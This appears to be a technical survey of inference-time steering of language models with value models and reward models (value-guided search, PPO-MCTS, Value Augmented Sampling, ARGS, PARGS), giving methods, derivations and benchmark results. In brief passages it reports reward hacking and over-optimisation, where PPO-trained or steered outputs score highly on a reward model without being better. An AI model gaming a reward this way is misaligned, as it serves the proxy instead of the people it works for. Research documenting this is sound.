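In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) got their best results on long mathematical reasoning with blocks of 4,096 tokens. They trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million solutions averaging about 12,000 tokens each. As in CD-FUDGE, the target for every prefix was the final outcome, but the model learned to classify that outcome as correct, incorrect or unfinished instead of minimising a squared error.

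Wang, Zhou and colleagues also trained their value model on prefixes from four models but completions from only one. Four DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters generated 14 solutions to each problem. The researchers cut each solution at four random points, and the smallest model generated a new ending from each cut. The value model therefore learned how well the smallest model would finish a solution, using a much wider range of beginnings than the smallest model would have generated alone.

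To generate an answer, the search keeps several partial solutions, samples two blocks from each, and retains the best half of the results. It finishes with a vote on the answer in which the value model's scores are the weights. The following are average accuracies on four high-school mathematics competitions, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model as the base and a budget of 256 solutions per problem:

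| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unweighted majority vote | 39.7 |
| Block search with Math-Shepherd, a 7B guide that scores reasoning steps | 41.6 |
| Block search with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same data | 42.3 |
| Weighted vote with the value model, no search | 43.2 |
| Block search with the value model | 45.7 |

Weighting complete solutions by their scores accounts for much of the gain over the unweighted vote, and the search adds another 2.5 points. The reward model was the same size as the value model and was trained on the same solutions, so its lower score supports training a guide to predict outcomes rather than preferences between responses.

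### New base models and combined rewards

A mean value describes the completions of one base model, so a scorer may underrate beginnings that only a stronger model could finish well. Blockwise selection can tolerate some of this error because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Mudgal and colleagues report that a scorer still worked, without retraining, on a base model that had played no part in its training. The mathematics experiments tested a similar transfer, using a value model that had learned only from endings written by the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Guiding a 7-billion-parameter model with it raised average accuracy from 50.5% with majority voting to 56.4%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the average rose only from 59.6% to 61.0%, and accuracy on one of the four competitions fell from 67.0% to 59.6%. The larger models also had smaller sampling budgets, so model size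 may not be the only reason the benefit shrank.

A scorer can also guide a model that has already been fine-tuned. Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise CD-Q to four DPO-trained versions of the base model, again without retraining the scorer. Blockwise CD-Q alone needed K = 32 samples per block to win about 70% of comparisons with the original base model, while the combination with DPO needed as few as four. They estimated the combined method's KL divergence by adding the DPO model's divergence to the blockwise bound. This sum is an approximation because the DPO term should be averaged over the combined method's responses.

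Combining two rewards is simpler with mean values than with FUDGE's probabilities. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so if r₁ and r₂ have mean values V₁ and V₂, the mean value of 2r₁ + r₂ is exactly 2V₁ + V₂. This doesn't require FUDGE's assumption of independence.

The earlier version of the paper combined rewards for safety and length. Selecting for safety alone made best-of-N's replies about three times as long, possibly because the reward model scored longer replies as safer, while blockwise CD-Q's replies hardly changed in length. Adding a reward for length made the replies longer under both methods and lowered the safety win rate.

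### Why blocks did better than the tokenwise rule

The tokenwise rule is the exact solution to its objective when the mean values are exact. Its poor results on human preferences therefore come from errors in the scores or from the objective.

Scoring errors matter more for single tokens than for blocks because one token usually changes the expected reward very little. By the Bellman identity, the changes in mean value along a base-model response average zero at every step, so their variances sum to the variance of the final reward. Suppose the reward has standard deviation σ and its variance is spread evenly over a 128-token response. A typical token then changes the mean value by σ/√128, or about 0.09σ, and a block of 32 tokens changes it by 0.5σ. A scorer with independent errors of about 0.3σ could often tell a good block from a bad one, but its comparisons between single tokens would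 be mostly noise.

Tokenwise steering also uses the scorer 128 times in such a reply, while blockwise selection makes four choices. Each mistake becomes part of the prefix for the next step, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is how an imperfect value model causes cascading errors.

Blockwise steering also chooses only among blocks sampled from the base model, so a very improbable token seldom becomes a candidate, however much the scorer overrates it. Tokenwise steering can raise such a token's probability directly. The safety tests in the earlier version of the paper show signs of this kind of over-optimisation. Tokenwise steering raised the average safety score in 9 of 12 settings, by at most 6.6%, when responses were scored by the reward model that had supplied the training targets. When they were scored by a larger reward model not used in the steering, the average fell in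 9 of 10 settings, by 27% in the worst case. The two sets of tests used somewhat different steering strengths, but the contrast suggests that part of the small gain was specific to one reward model.

In the length experiment, however, CD-FUDGE's noisy scores worked reasonably well tokenwise and badly blockwise, the opposite of what accumulating errors would produce. Random errors may partly cancel over many small adjustments, whereas taking the highest of K noisy scores tends to select the largest error. Consistent errors, such as overrating every cautious phrase, would add up under tokenwise steering. If so, the better method depends on both the kind and the size of the scorer's errors, but Mudgal and colleagues did not test this.

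There are also theoretical reasons to expect selecting among samples to work well. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified model that draws every token independently, with a reward that is a sum of token scores. As responses get longer, the expected reward per token of best-of-N approaches that of the best possible distribution with the same KL divergence. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) extended the result to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with rewards that are sums of local scores. Length and repetition penalties can have this form, but helpfulness generally cannot, since one false statement may ruin an otherwise good answer.

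In both results, N has to grow exponentially with the length of the response. If the allowed divergence is 0.05 per token, a response of 100 tokens needs about e^5, or 148, samples, and one of 500 tokens needs about 70 billion. A single block of 32 tokens needs about five, so blockwise selection keeps the number of samples manageable for long responses. However, the proofs assume that the program can compare exact rewards for complete responses, while blockwise selection relies on a scorer's predictions for unfinished ones.

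## Value Augmented Sampling and PPO-MCTS: value models from reinforcement learning

Mudgal and colleagues trained their prefix scorers specifically to guide decoding, but PPO fine-tuning already trains a similar value model alongside the language model to predict the reward of an unfinished response. Developers usually discard this value model after training, but PPO-MCTS uses it to guide decoding. Value Augmented Sampling (VAS) instead trains a new value model for a language model whose weights stay fixed.

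### Tree search with PPO's value model

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, steer a base model that has already been fine-tuned with PPO. PPO also trains a value model on prefixes that the language model generates during training. This value model predicts the final reward minus the KL penalties on the remaining tokens.

The guide works through Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo. Before choosing each token, the program explores a tree of possible continuations, in which every node is a prefix and every branch adds one token. It records how often it has visited each prefix, N, and keeps an estimate Q of the reward each branch leads to. One round of the search has four steps:

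1. **Select.** Starting from the current prefix s, the program follows the branch with the highest Q(s, z) + c · π(z | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, z)), and repeats this until it reaches a prefix it has not yet evaluated. The second term favours tokens that the base model finds likely and the search has rarely tried.
2. **Expand.** The base model processes the new prefix, and its k most probable next tokens become new branches.
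3. **Evaluate.** The value model scores the new prefix, which saves the program from having to complete the response.
4. **Back up.** The program returns to the starting prefix along the same path, adding one to each visit count and updating the value estimates.

After S rounds, the program chooses the next token according to how often the search visited each candidate.

In one example, the model must give a positive ending to "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one". PPO's language model gives "bad" the highest probability, but the search chooses "person". Suppose that the search has visited the prompt nine times and c is 1. "Bad" has a probability of 0.5, six visits and a Q of 0.2, so its selection score is 0.2 + 0.5 × 3/7, or 0.41. "Person" has a probability of 0.2, one visit and a Q of 0.6, so its score is 0.6 + 0.2 × 3/2, or 0.90. The next round therefore explores a word after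 "person". If the value model scores that longer prefix at 0.8, the Q of "person" rises to 0.8, ignoring the KL penalty, because the search has tried no other continuation.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues changed the standard algorithm so that new branches start with their parent's value instead of zero. PPO's values can be in the tens, so the search might never visit a branch that started at zero. Without the change, the success rate on positive sentiment was at least 7 percentage points lower.

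### What the search gained, and what it cost

The researchers tested PPO-MCTS on four tasks. In the commonsense task, the steered model writes a fact relevant to a question, and a second model uses that fact to answer the question.

| Task | Measure | PPO model alone | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive endings to negative prompts | Success (%) | 52.4 | 86.7 |
| Negative endings to positive prompts | Success (%) | 65.3 | 91.1 |
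| Reducing toxicity | Average worst score of 25 texts (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Commonsense questions | Correct answers (%) | 58.7 | 59.1 |
| Helpful and harmless chat | Average reward | 1.72 | 1.75 |

All the large gains were on continuations of at most 20 tokens by GPT-2 Large. The gain was small on chat, where a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote replies of up to 256 tokens. In the negative-sentiment test, human readers found the search's text more negative, by 47% to 29%, but found the PPO model's own text more relevant to the prompt, by 50% to 30%.

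The value model steered text poorly without the search. When Liu, Cohen and colleagues used its scores to choose each token directly, the success rate for positive sentiment was 62.5%. In the chat test, this method lowered the average reward from the unsteered PPO model's 1.72 to 0.89. Searching with the reward model instead of the value model gave 81.0% on positive sentiment and less fluent text, which supports using a model trained on partial responses to guide the search.

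The reward model was better than the value model for evaluating finished text. Best-of-50 reached 72.2% when selection used the reward model and 51.5% when it used the value model. Liu, Cohen and colleagues point out that PPO does not train the value model to match the reward of a complete response.

If the policy and value models are the same size, the search takes about 2S times as much computation as ordinary sampling, where S is the number of search rounds per token. The sentiment results used 50 rounds, or 100 times the computation, though reusing parts of the tree reduces this somewhat. Ten rounds gave a success rate of 79.0%, and twenty gave 82.9%. Training with PPO for ten times as many steps reached 86.3% without any search, but perplexity rose to 4.12, compared with 3.42 for PPO-MCTS. For a model with many users, longer training may therefore require less total computation. Combining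 the two methods, with five times as many PPO steps followed by search, reached 96.2%.

### Learning the value of a model that stays fixed

In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) sample responses from the frozen base model, score them with a reward model and train a separate value model on the results. Their tokenwise rule uses the mean value as the guide's score. Mudgal and colleagues derived the same rule independently at about the same time.

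In PPO, the value model has to predict the results of a language model that keeps changing. A prefix that the language model used to finish badly may have good prospects after a few hundred updates, so its old value is wrong. Errors in the value model also distort the next update to the language model. Han and colleagues suspect that this circularity is why PPO often does worse than best-of-N. With a frozen base model, every prefix has one correct value, and old samples remain valid.

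A fixed target also makes the value model easy to check. The researchers had the base model complete each of a set of partial responses ten times, then compared the value model's predictions with the average rewards. Increasing the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples reduced the value model's mean squared error from 0.852 to 0.676 and raised the steered model's reward from 0.287 to 0.411.

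As in CD-Q, the values in Value Augmented Sampling are estimated for completions by the unsteered model, even though steering continues at every later token. Han and colleagues assume that the base model needs only a small change, in which case this mismatch should matter little.

### TD(λ)

VAS trains its value model with TD(λ), a standard temporal difference (TD) method from reinforcement learning. This λ is unrelated to the guidance strength, which is written here as w to avoid confusion.

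The targets in CD-FUDGE are noisy, and those in CD-Q repeat the value model's errors. As a compromise, TD(λ) uses a weighted average of the final reward and the value model's estimates for all later prefixes. The estimate one token later has weight 1 − λ, the estimate two tokens later has weight (1 − λ)λ, and so on, with the remaining weight on the final reward.

Suppose a prefix is three tokens from the end of a response whose final reward is 1, and the value model estimates 0.4 and 0.7 for the next two prefixes. At w = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625. Setting w = 1 gives CD-FUDGE's target, and w = 0 uses only the next estimate.

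Han and colleagues set w to 0.95 in most experiments. The final reward then has 63% of the weight ten tokens before the end of a response, but less than 1% a hundred tokens before it. The value model therefore learns the values of early prefixes mostly from its own estimates for later ones. With w = 0, the results were slightly worse.

### Scoring only the most likely tokens

The value model outputs one number per prefix, so VAS, like FUDGE, scores only the base model's k most probable tokens. It gives every other token the average of those k values.

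The average matters because a reward scale has no natural zero. Suppose all the scored tokens have values near −3 and λ is 1. If the other tokens had a value of zero, their probabilities would grow about 20-fold relative to the scored ones, and the sampler would start choosing tokens that are very unlikely under the base model. Removing the average made the results considerably worse. In a test on summaries with λ = 5, scoring 10 or 20 tokens worked better than scoring 100 or 200, possibly because a small k keeps the text closer to the base model's.

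A model that outputs values for all next tokens at once, like CD-Q's scorer, would need much less compute. Han and colleagues tried several versions, but none performed as well as the model that outputs a single value. Rare tokens have so few examples in the training data that their values remain almost arbitrary. Computing targets by averaging over the whole vocabulary, as CD-Q does, worked much worse than using only the token the base model sampled, probably because the average includes those arbitrary values.

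### The cost formulas

Let m be the computation the base model needs per token, n the computation the value or reward model needs, and T the length of the response. Han and colleagues give these estimates:

- fine-tuned model: T² · m
- best-of-N: N · T² · (m + n)
- VAS: T² · (m + k · n)

All three share the factor T², so the comparison depends only on the remaining factors. The following example uses a 7-billion-parameter base model, k = 20, and a 0.78-billion-parameter reward model for best-of-128, and assumes that computation is proportional to model size.

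| Method | Cost relative to a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 1 |
| VAS, 1-billion-parameter value model | 3.9 |
| VAS, 7-billion-parameter value model | 21 |
| Best-of-128 | 142 |

With the larger value model, VAS needs about a seventh of the computation of best-of-128, consistent with the paper's figure of at least six times the efficiency. The measured speedup in decoding on one GPU was smaller, about 4.4 times. VAS still needs far more computation than a fine-tuned model unless the value model is small. In a chat test, a 7-billion-parameter base model guided by a 1-billion-parameter value model won 68% of comparisons with the unsteered model, though larger value models did better.

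### Results on summaries, chat and tool use

For summarisation, Han and colleagues trained three separate guides for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. One rewarded summaries whose claims all come from the source article (attribution), one rewarded coverage of the main ideas, and one rewarded conciseness. GPT-4 then compared the summaries in pairs. The table shows how often it preferred VAS, in per cent:

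| Compared with | Average | Conciseness | Main ideas | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75.0 | 74.9 | 77.0 | 73.1 |
| PPO | 60.1 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| PPO with tree search | 57.0 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 62.2 |
| FUDGE | 59.7 | 58.8 | 61.1 | 59.2 |
| Best-of-128 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 49.7 |

VAS roughly matched best-of-128 with a fraction of the computation. It also beat PPO-MCTS, which was limited to only 11 rounds of search per token to match VAS's computation. Liu, Cohen and colleagues had used 10 to 50 rounds per token.

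PPO earned a higher conciseness reward than VAS, but GPT-4 preferred VAS's summaries. Han and colleagues see this as reward hacking, in which a model finds text that the reward model overrates. However, they asked GPT-4 to choose the better output in general and did not mention conciseness. Some of PPO's summaries may have been concise, as intended, but too brief to be useful.

In the chat test, GPT-4 rated VAS's responses above DPO's in 55% of comparisons. PPO did badly, but Han and colleagues could not get it to train stably on this dataset with any of three implementations and more than 20 settings, so the result is weak evidence about how a well-tuned PPO model would perform. VAS also preserved more of the base model's other abilities than DPO did. When the two were set to equal win rates on chat, VAS scored 31.1% on medical questions and DPO 25.9%, compared with 33.8% for the base model.

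The method also works through a restricted interface. Han and colleagues collected 8,000 attempts by GPT-3.5 to search for homes using programming commands, and trained a 1-billion-parameter value model on whether each attempt succeeded. At each step, they took the five most likely tokens from OpenAI's interface and chose the one with the highest combined score from the two models. Success rose from 17.4% to 27.9% when the prompt only described the commands, and from 62.8% to 84.5% when it included a worked example. Five candidates were evidently enough because few tokens make sense at any point in a command.

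### Does a value model beat a classifier?

VAS's 59.7% win rate over FUDGE on summaries could come entirely from a difference in training data, though Han and colleagues present it as evidence for using a value model instead of a classifier. FUDGE's classifier learned from an existing dataset of summaries that people had labelled, while the value model learned from the base model's own summaries, scored by the same reward model that VAS optimises for. FUDGE's estimates are right only when the base model writes the completions in its training data.

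The chat test is fairer because the researchers trained a version of FUDGE, which they call Online FUDGE, on the base model's responses and their rewards, using the same procedure as VAS except that w was 1. VAS still achieved higher reward at a given KL divergence, so TD(λ) itself appears to help.

Liu, Li and colleagues repeated this comparison on the newer Llama 3 8B, again training both guides on samples from the base model. GPT-4 preferred VAS to the unsteered model in 68.5% of comparisons, and preferred FUDGE to the unsteered model in 64.9%. With only 300 test prompts, this gap could be partly due to chance. When the same guides ranked blocks of text in a beam search, their rewards were almost equal. Both scored about 2.7 on chat, while on summaries VAS scored 4.15 and FUDGE 4.05. The choice between TD(λ) and plain regression on the final reward therefore seems to make only a small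 difference when both guides are trained on the base model's samples.

### Critic-guided decoding and ILQL

Value guidance for language models predates both methods. In *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) also trained a value model, or critic, on samples from a frozen model. Their method multiplies the probability of each of the ten most likely tokens by V(s, z) / V(s), so a token gains probability if it improves the expected outcome. Dividing by V(s) keeps the ten scored tokens on the same scale as the others, much as the average does in VAS.

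The topic experiment used training responses sampled at a temperature of 2 to train the critic on a wider range of prefixes. But the completions were also sampled at this temperature, so the critic estimates the expected reward under a more random model than the one it later steers.

On the detoxification test from the DExperts paper, critic-guided decoding lowered the toxicity probability to 0.081, compared with 0.128 for DExperts with large experts. Its reported perplexity was also much lower, at 17.0 against 32.4, but this comparison is unreliable because Kim and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier work and sampled from only the ten most likely tokens, which makes any text more predictable. Unsteered GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 11.3 in their table and 25.5 in the DExperts paper.

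In a test with film reviews, 90% of the steered texts were positive, compared with 94% for a model fine-tuned with PPO. Adding critic guidance to the PPO model raised its rate to 99%. As in PPO-MCTS, guidance helped even a model already trained on the same reward.

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) learns from a fixed collection of text with rewards and needs no new samples. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) train one output, Q, to estimate the value of adding a particular token to the prefix and another, V, to estimate the value of the prefix itself. During generation, ILQL adds a multiple of Q − V to each token's logit.

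VAS learns an average value, whereas ILQL is trained to estimate a value closer to the best outcome that the data support. Its training loss for V penalises underestimates of Q more than overestimates, which pushes V above the average. Suppose reviews beginning "The movie was" always receive a reward of 0.7, while those beginning "The movie wasn't" receive 0.2 four times out of five and 1.0 otherwise. The mean values are 0.7 and 0.36, so VAS would favour "was". ILQL can favour "wasn't", because a well-steered model could then write the review that receives 1.0.

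Snell and colleagues therefore describe guidance by classifiers such as FUDGE as one step of improvement over the training data, while ILQL takes many steps. In practice, aiming for the best outcome makes the values harder to learn. When Han and colleagues trained a version of ILQL on fresh samples for summarisation, it did worse than VAS.

### Tests on newer reasoning models

PPO-MCTS depends on a value model that many developers no longer train. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), recent reasoning models have been trained without one because comparing several responses to the same prompt can replace it.

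Even when a PPO value model is available, it may evaluate individual steps poorly. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) divided reasoning responses at fixed points and estimated the chance of success at each point by sampling many completions. They then checked whether PPO's value model correctly predicted if that chance rose or fell between points. It was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, compared with 50% for guessing.

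Even when trained for a frozen Qwen3-8B-Base, standard value models predicted the direction correctly only about 51% of the time. A redesigned value model, which adds up a contribution from each token, reached 52.7%. The redesign improved PPO training considerably, but Wang, Li and colleagues did not use it to steer a frozen model. Their results suggest that token-by-token guidance would be difficult on long mathematical solutions, where the only reward is for a correct final answer.

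Value models score longer stretches of text more accurately. Li, Li and colleagues trained a value model with PPO on solutions by Qwen3-4B-Base, and measured how often it scored a prefix of a correct solution above a prefix of an incorrect one. Across different problems, it did so about 96% of the time after 256 tokens, but mostly because its scores reflected how hard each problem was. Guiding decoding requires comparing attempts at the same problem, where the model's accuracy started near chance and reached 84% after 4,096 tokens.

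This agrees with the mathematics experiments of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in which accuracy fell when the blocks were shorter than 4,096 tokens. Accuracy also fell when blocks were chosen at random, so their value model was contributing to the search as well as to the final vote. Scoring so rarely takes well under 1% of the computation used to generate the text.

Li, Li and colleagues also found that their value model gave lower scores to longer solutions, even among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome. When they used the raw score as a training reward, the language model stopped reasoning. They prevented this by correcting the score for length and reducing it to pass or fail. Steering with the uncorrected value model could have a similar effect, since it would favour prefixes that lead to shorter solutions.

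## ARGS and PARGS: reward models trained on whole or partial responses

Training a value model requires sampling and scoring many responses first. ARGS ("alignment as reward-guided search") avoids this work by scoring every prefix with an ordinary reward model, which was trained only to compare finished responses.

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, append each of the base model's k most probable tokens to the prefix s and compute

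score(z | s) = log π_ref(z | s) + λ · r(s, z)

The greedy version picks the token with the highest score, and a second version samples from the softmax of the scores. The method follows the usual rule for tokenwise steering, except that it uses the reward of the unfinished text instead of a prediction of the finished text's reward.

For their main test, Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and trained a reward model on the dataset's 112,000 pairs. The reward model picked the preferred reply in 74.6% of validation pairs. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding, but the same reward model both guided the text and scored it, so some increase was almost certain. GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as good as greedy decoding on 64.3% of 300 prompts, and at least as good as nucleus sampling on 55.3%.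 Both figures include ties, so the second is close to what two equally good methods would get. Greedy decoding is also easy to beat because it repeats itself. When a user wanted help with a Christmas light show, greedy decoding asked the same question about strings of lights three times, while ARGS suggested a plan.

As λ increased, the average reward rose and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large λ favours short-term reward over the quality of the whole reply. If the scores were exact soft values, a higher λ could never lower the expected reward, so the fall suggests that the reward model predicts the final reward poorly from a prefix.

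### Reward-augmented decoding: a squared loss on every prefix

Shortly before ARGS, Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, had used the same steering rule with a guide trained on prefixes. Their training texts carry a human rating r̂ between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. As in FUDGE, every prefix takes the rating of its full text. With r_t for the guide's prediction after t tokens, the loss for a text of l tokens is

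Σ_t t · (r_t − r̂)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

For a four-token text, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so mistakes on early prefixes, which reveal little about the ending, count less. Because the weights are divided by their total, when a 10-token text and a 20-token text begin the same way, the shorter one has 3.8 times as much influence on the score of their shared beginning. The guide therefore learns an average rating that gives more weight to short completions. These completions also come from people writing online comments rather than from the base model, the same mismatch as in FUDGE's translation experiment.

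The guide is a GPT-2 Small model that reads text only from left to right. Adding a token doesn't change the calculations for earlier tokens, so the guide can store them and process only the new token for each candidate. Many reward models read in both directions and have to process the whole text again for each candidate.

Deng and Raffel repeated the DExperts detoxification test on GPT-2 Large, scoring the 20 most probable tokens:

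| Method | Average worst toxicity of 25 texts | Prompts with a toxic text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 5.5% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 2.1% | 32.4 |
| Reward-augmented decoding, λ = 20 | 0.232 | 4.2% | 12.6 |
| Reward-augmented decoding, λ = 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| Reward-augmented decoding, λ = 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 20.0 |

The values of λ are large because all ratings lie between 0 and 1 and one token rarely changes the prediction much. The toxicity scores are comparable because Deng and Raffel rescored the earlier methods' texts with the current version of the toxicity classifier. The perplexities for GeDi and DExperts come from the DExperts paper, which has a higher baseline of 25.5, so they can't be compared directly with the perplexity of reward-augmented decoding. Relative to their own baselines, DExperts raised perplexity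 by 27% and reward-augmented decoding at λ = 100 by 21%, so the difference in fluency is much smaller than it looks in the table.

With 20 candidates per token, the method takes 3.4 times as much computation as GPT-2 Large alone, and only 3% more than LLaMA 65B alone. However, it was less effective on the larger model, where the toxicity score fell from 0.337 to 0.232 at λ = 100. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because LLaMA and the guide split text into different tokens, and they recommend a guide from the same family as the base model.

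### What training on whole responses leaves undetermined

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model can minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and still assign any scores to prefixes, because the loss contains only the rewards of complete responses. For a four-token response with a reward of 2, the scores after each token could be 0, 0, 0, 2 or 5, −3, 1, 2, and the loss would be the same.

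A reward model could output zero for every partial response and the full reward only once the response is complete. It would rank finished responses perfectly, but in ARGS it would add zero to every candidate's score until the response is about to end, so the base model would generate almost all of the text without guidance.

The proof shows that the loss allows this behavior, but not that trained reward models behave this way. A network that has learned to give lower scores to insults in finished replies will probably do the same in unfinished ones. Some errors are also harmless. If a reward model lowers the score of all unfinished text by the same amount, the softmax cancels the difference. Rashid and colleagues also list reward-augmented decoding among the methods with this flaw, although its loss sets a target for every prefix.

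Rashid and colleagues checked a real reward model's scores by asking two people to compare pairs of Reddit summaries, some of them cut short, and choose the more promising one. The model, trained on whole summaries, agreed with them on 80% of complete pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of pairs cut to a quarter, half and three-quarters of their length. Guessing would give 50%. But there were only ten pairs at each length, and people may also be poor judges of a quarter of a summary.

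Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, found that prefix scores can be informative. They generated replies of up to 128 tokens to 50 prompts and scored them with an off-the-shelf preference reward model after every 32 tokens. The correlation with the final reward was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Some correlation is inevitable, because the first three blocks make up three-quarters of the final text. The scores were also good enough to steer generation. Choosing the best of 30 blocks at each of four steps takes as much sampling as choosing the best of 30 full replies, but it had a higher win rate over unsteered text, as judged by GPT-4.1, for six of the eight base models on the Anthropic dialogue data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rates were 76.0% for blockwise selection and 68.7% for best-of-30.

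Whole-response reward models therefore seem able to compare long blocks. The evidence is less favorable for choosing single tokens, which requires much finer distinctions. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) ran ARGS on prompts that call for long answers and found that its usual weight of 1.5 produced gibberish. The largest weight that avoided this was 0.4. ARGS is still a common baseline, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) runs it with weights of 0.5 and 1.

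### PARGS: cutting both responses at the same length

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to train the reward model on prefixes as well. They call it PARGS, for "partial alignment as reward-guided sampling". It takes a preference pair, cuts both responses after i tokens, and treats the beginning of the preferred response as the preferred beginning:

loss at length i = −log σ( r(x, first i tokens of y_w) − r(x, first i tokens of y_l) )

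Suppose people prefer "Practise your release first" to "Just throw it harder" as advice on bowling. At i = 2, the reward model learns to score "Practise your" above "Just throw". If one response is shorter, padding fills the gap. Training on every possible length would take a lot of compute, so PARGS trains on a random selection of them.

Nobody has judged these beginnings, and many of the labels are close to meaningless. As in FUDGE, though, enough contradictory labels average out into a probability. Rashid and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the trained scores satisfy

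σ( r(x, s₁) − r(x, s₂) ) = the probability, in the preference data, that a response beginning with s₁ beats one beginning with s₂

If responses that begin with s₁ win three out of four such comparisons, the gap between the scores is log 3, or about 1.1. So a prefix's score reflects how often responses that begin with it win. When the two responses start with the same words, the gap for those shared prefixes is always zero, so training on them doesn't change the reward model.

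The result needs a further condition, because one score per prefix cannot reproduce every set of win rates. Suppose responses beginning with A always have a reward of 0, those beginning with B always have 1, and those beginning with C have 4 or −4 equally often. By the Bradley-Terry formula, B beats A 73% of the time, and C beats A 50% of the time. To match both rates, A and C must have the same score, and B's must be one point higher. Those scores imply that C beats B 27% of the time, but the true rate is 48%. Even with unlimited data, training can therefore only approximate the three win rates.

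### Why the sampler mixes two policies

PARGS samples the next token in proportion to π_ref(z | s) · exp(λ r(s, z)). To relate this to reward maximisation, Rashid and colleagues imagine a separate objective for each length. If every response stopped after i tokens, the best policy would be the tilted distribution over texts of that length:

π_i(s) ∝ π_ref(s) · exp(λ r(s))

Now let s have i − 1 tokens, and divide the policy for length i by the one for length i − 1:

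π_i(s, z) / π_{i−1}(s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) · exp(λ r(s, z)) / exp(λ r(s))

The last divisor is the same for every candidate z, so the ratio gives exactly the PARGS sampler. Its numerator and denominator come from two distributions that generally assign different probabilities to s. An ordinary next-token probability takes both from one distribution, and its denominator is the sum of its numerator over all tokens.

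For example, suppose the base model starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. Responses that begin with A get a reward of 2 or 0 equally often, and those that begin with B always get 1. If the preference data follows the same pattern, A and B each win half of their comparisons, so they get equal scores and PARGS leaves their probabilities at 0.5. The tilted distribution over complete responses at λ = 1 would choose A 61% of the time, because it gives extra weight to responses with a reward of 2.

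Rashid and colleagues accept this mismatch to keep the method fast, since computing the exact next-token probabilities would require a sum over all completions. The algebra holds for any prefix scores, including the arbitrary ones in ARGS, so it describes what PARGS samples from, but only experiments can show whether the samples are better.

### Results on summaries, dialogue and UltraFeedback

The summarisation test used GPT-2 Large to summarise Reddit posts, and the dialogue test used Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic data. The third test used Zephyr 7B on UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions. The figures are average rewards on 100 test samples per task, given by a different reward model from the one that guided PARGS. Most standard errors are around 0.2 for the first two tasks and 0.1 for UltraFeedback.

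| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered (top-k sampling) | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| CD-FUDGE | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS (greedy) | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampled | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – | – |

On summaries, PARGS clearly beat ARGS and roughly matched PPO and best-of-10. On dialogue, its lead over ARGS could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46), and on UltraFeedback the lead was barely significant (p = 0.04). Best-of-10 was far ahead of PARGS on both datasets.

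GPT-4's judgements follow the same pattern. GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS on 73% of summaries, but only by 49% to 40% on dialogue and 42% to 35% on UltraFeedback. It preferred best-of-10 to PARGS by 53% to 36% on dialogue and 52% to 29% on UltraFeedback. In 20 human comparisons with ARGS on UltraFeedback, PARGS won nine, tied ten and lost one.

Rashid and colleagues estimate that scoring ten candidates per token adds 4.3 times the base model's computation for GPT-2 Large and 0.47 times for Llama 2 7B, compared with nine times for best-of-10. They use Deng and Raffel's formula, which assumes that the guide processes text in one direction. Both tests used DeBERTa as the guide, which processes text in both directions and has to reprocess it for every candidate, so the added computation is probably higher than estimated.

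A fourth test, on English-to-German translation, paired machine translations with human corrections and treated the corrected version as preferred. These pairs suit the method because the two sentences are often identical up to the first correction, so the comparison at that point resembles the choice between next tokens during generation. In most preference data, the two responses diverge within a few words, and later prefixes have little in common. Greedy decoding scored 31.7 BLEU, ARGS 29.4 and greedy PARGS 33.2. This ranking matches the theory's prediction, but the standard errors are about 3.5 points, so the test is too small to confirm it.

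### Does training on prefixes explain the gain?

The table compares ARGS, which decodes greedily, with a method that samples. When both decode greedily, the lead on summaries falls from 0.79 to 0.49, and the lead on dialogue disappears.

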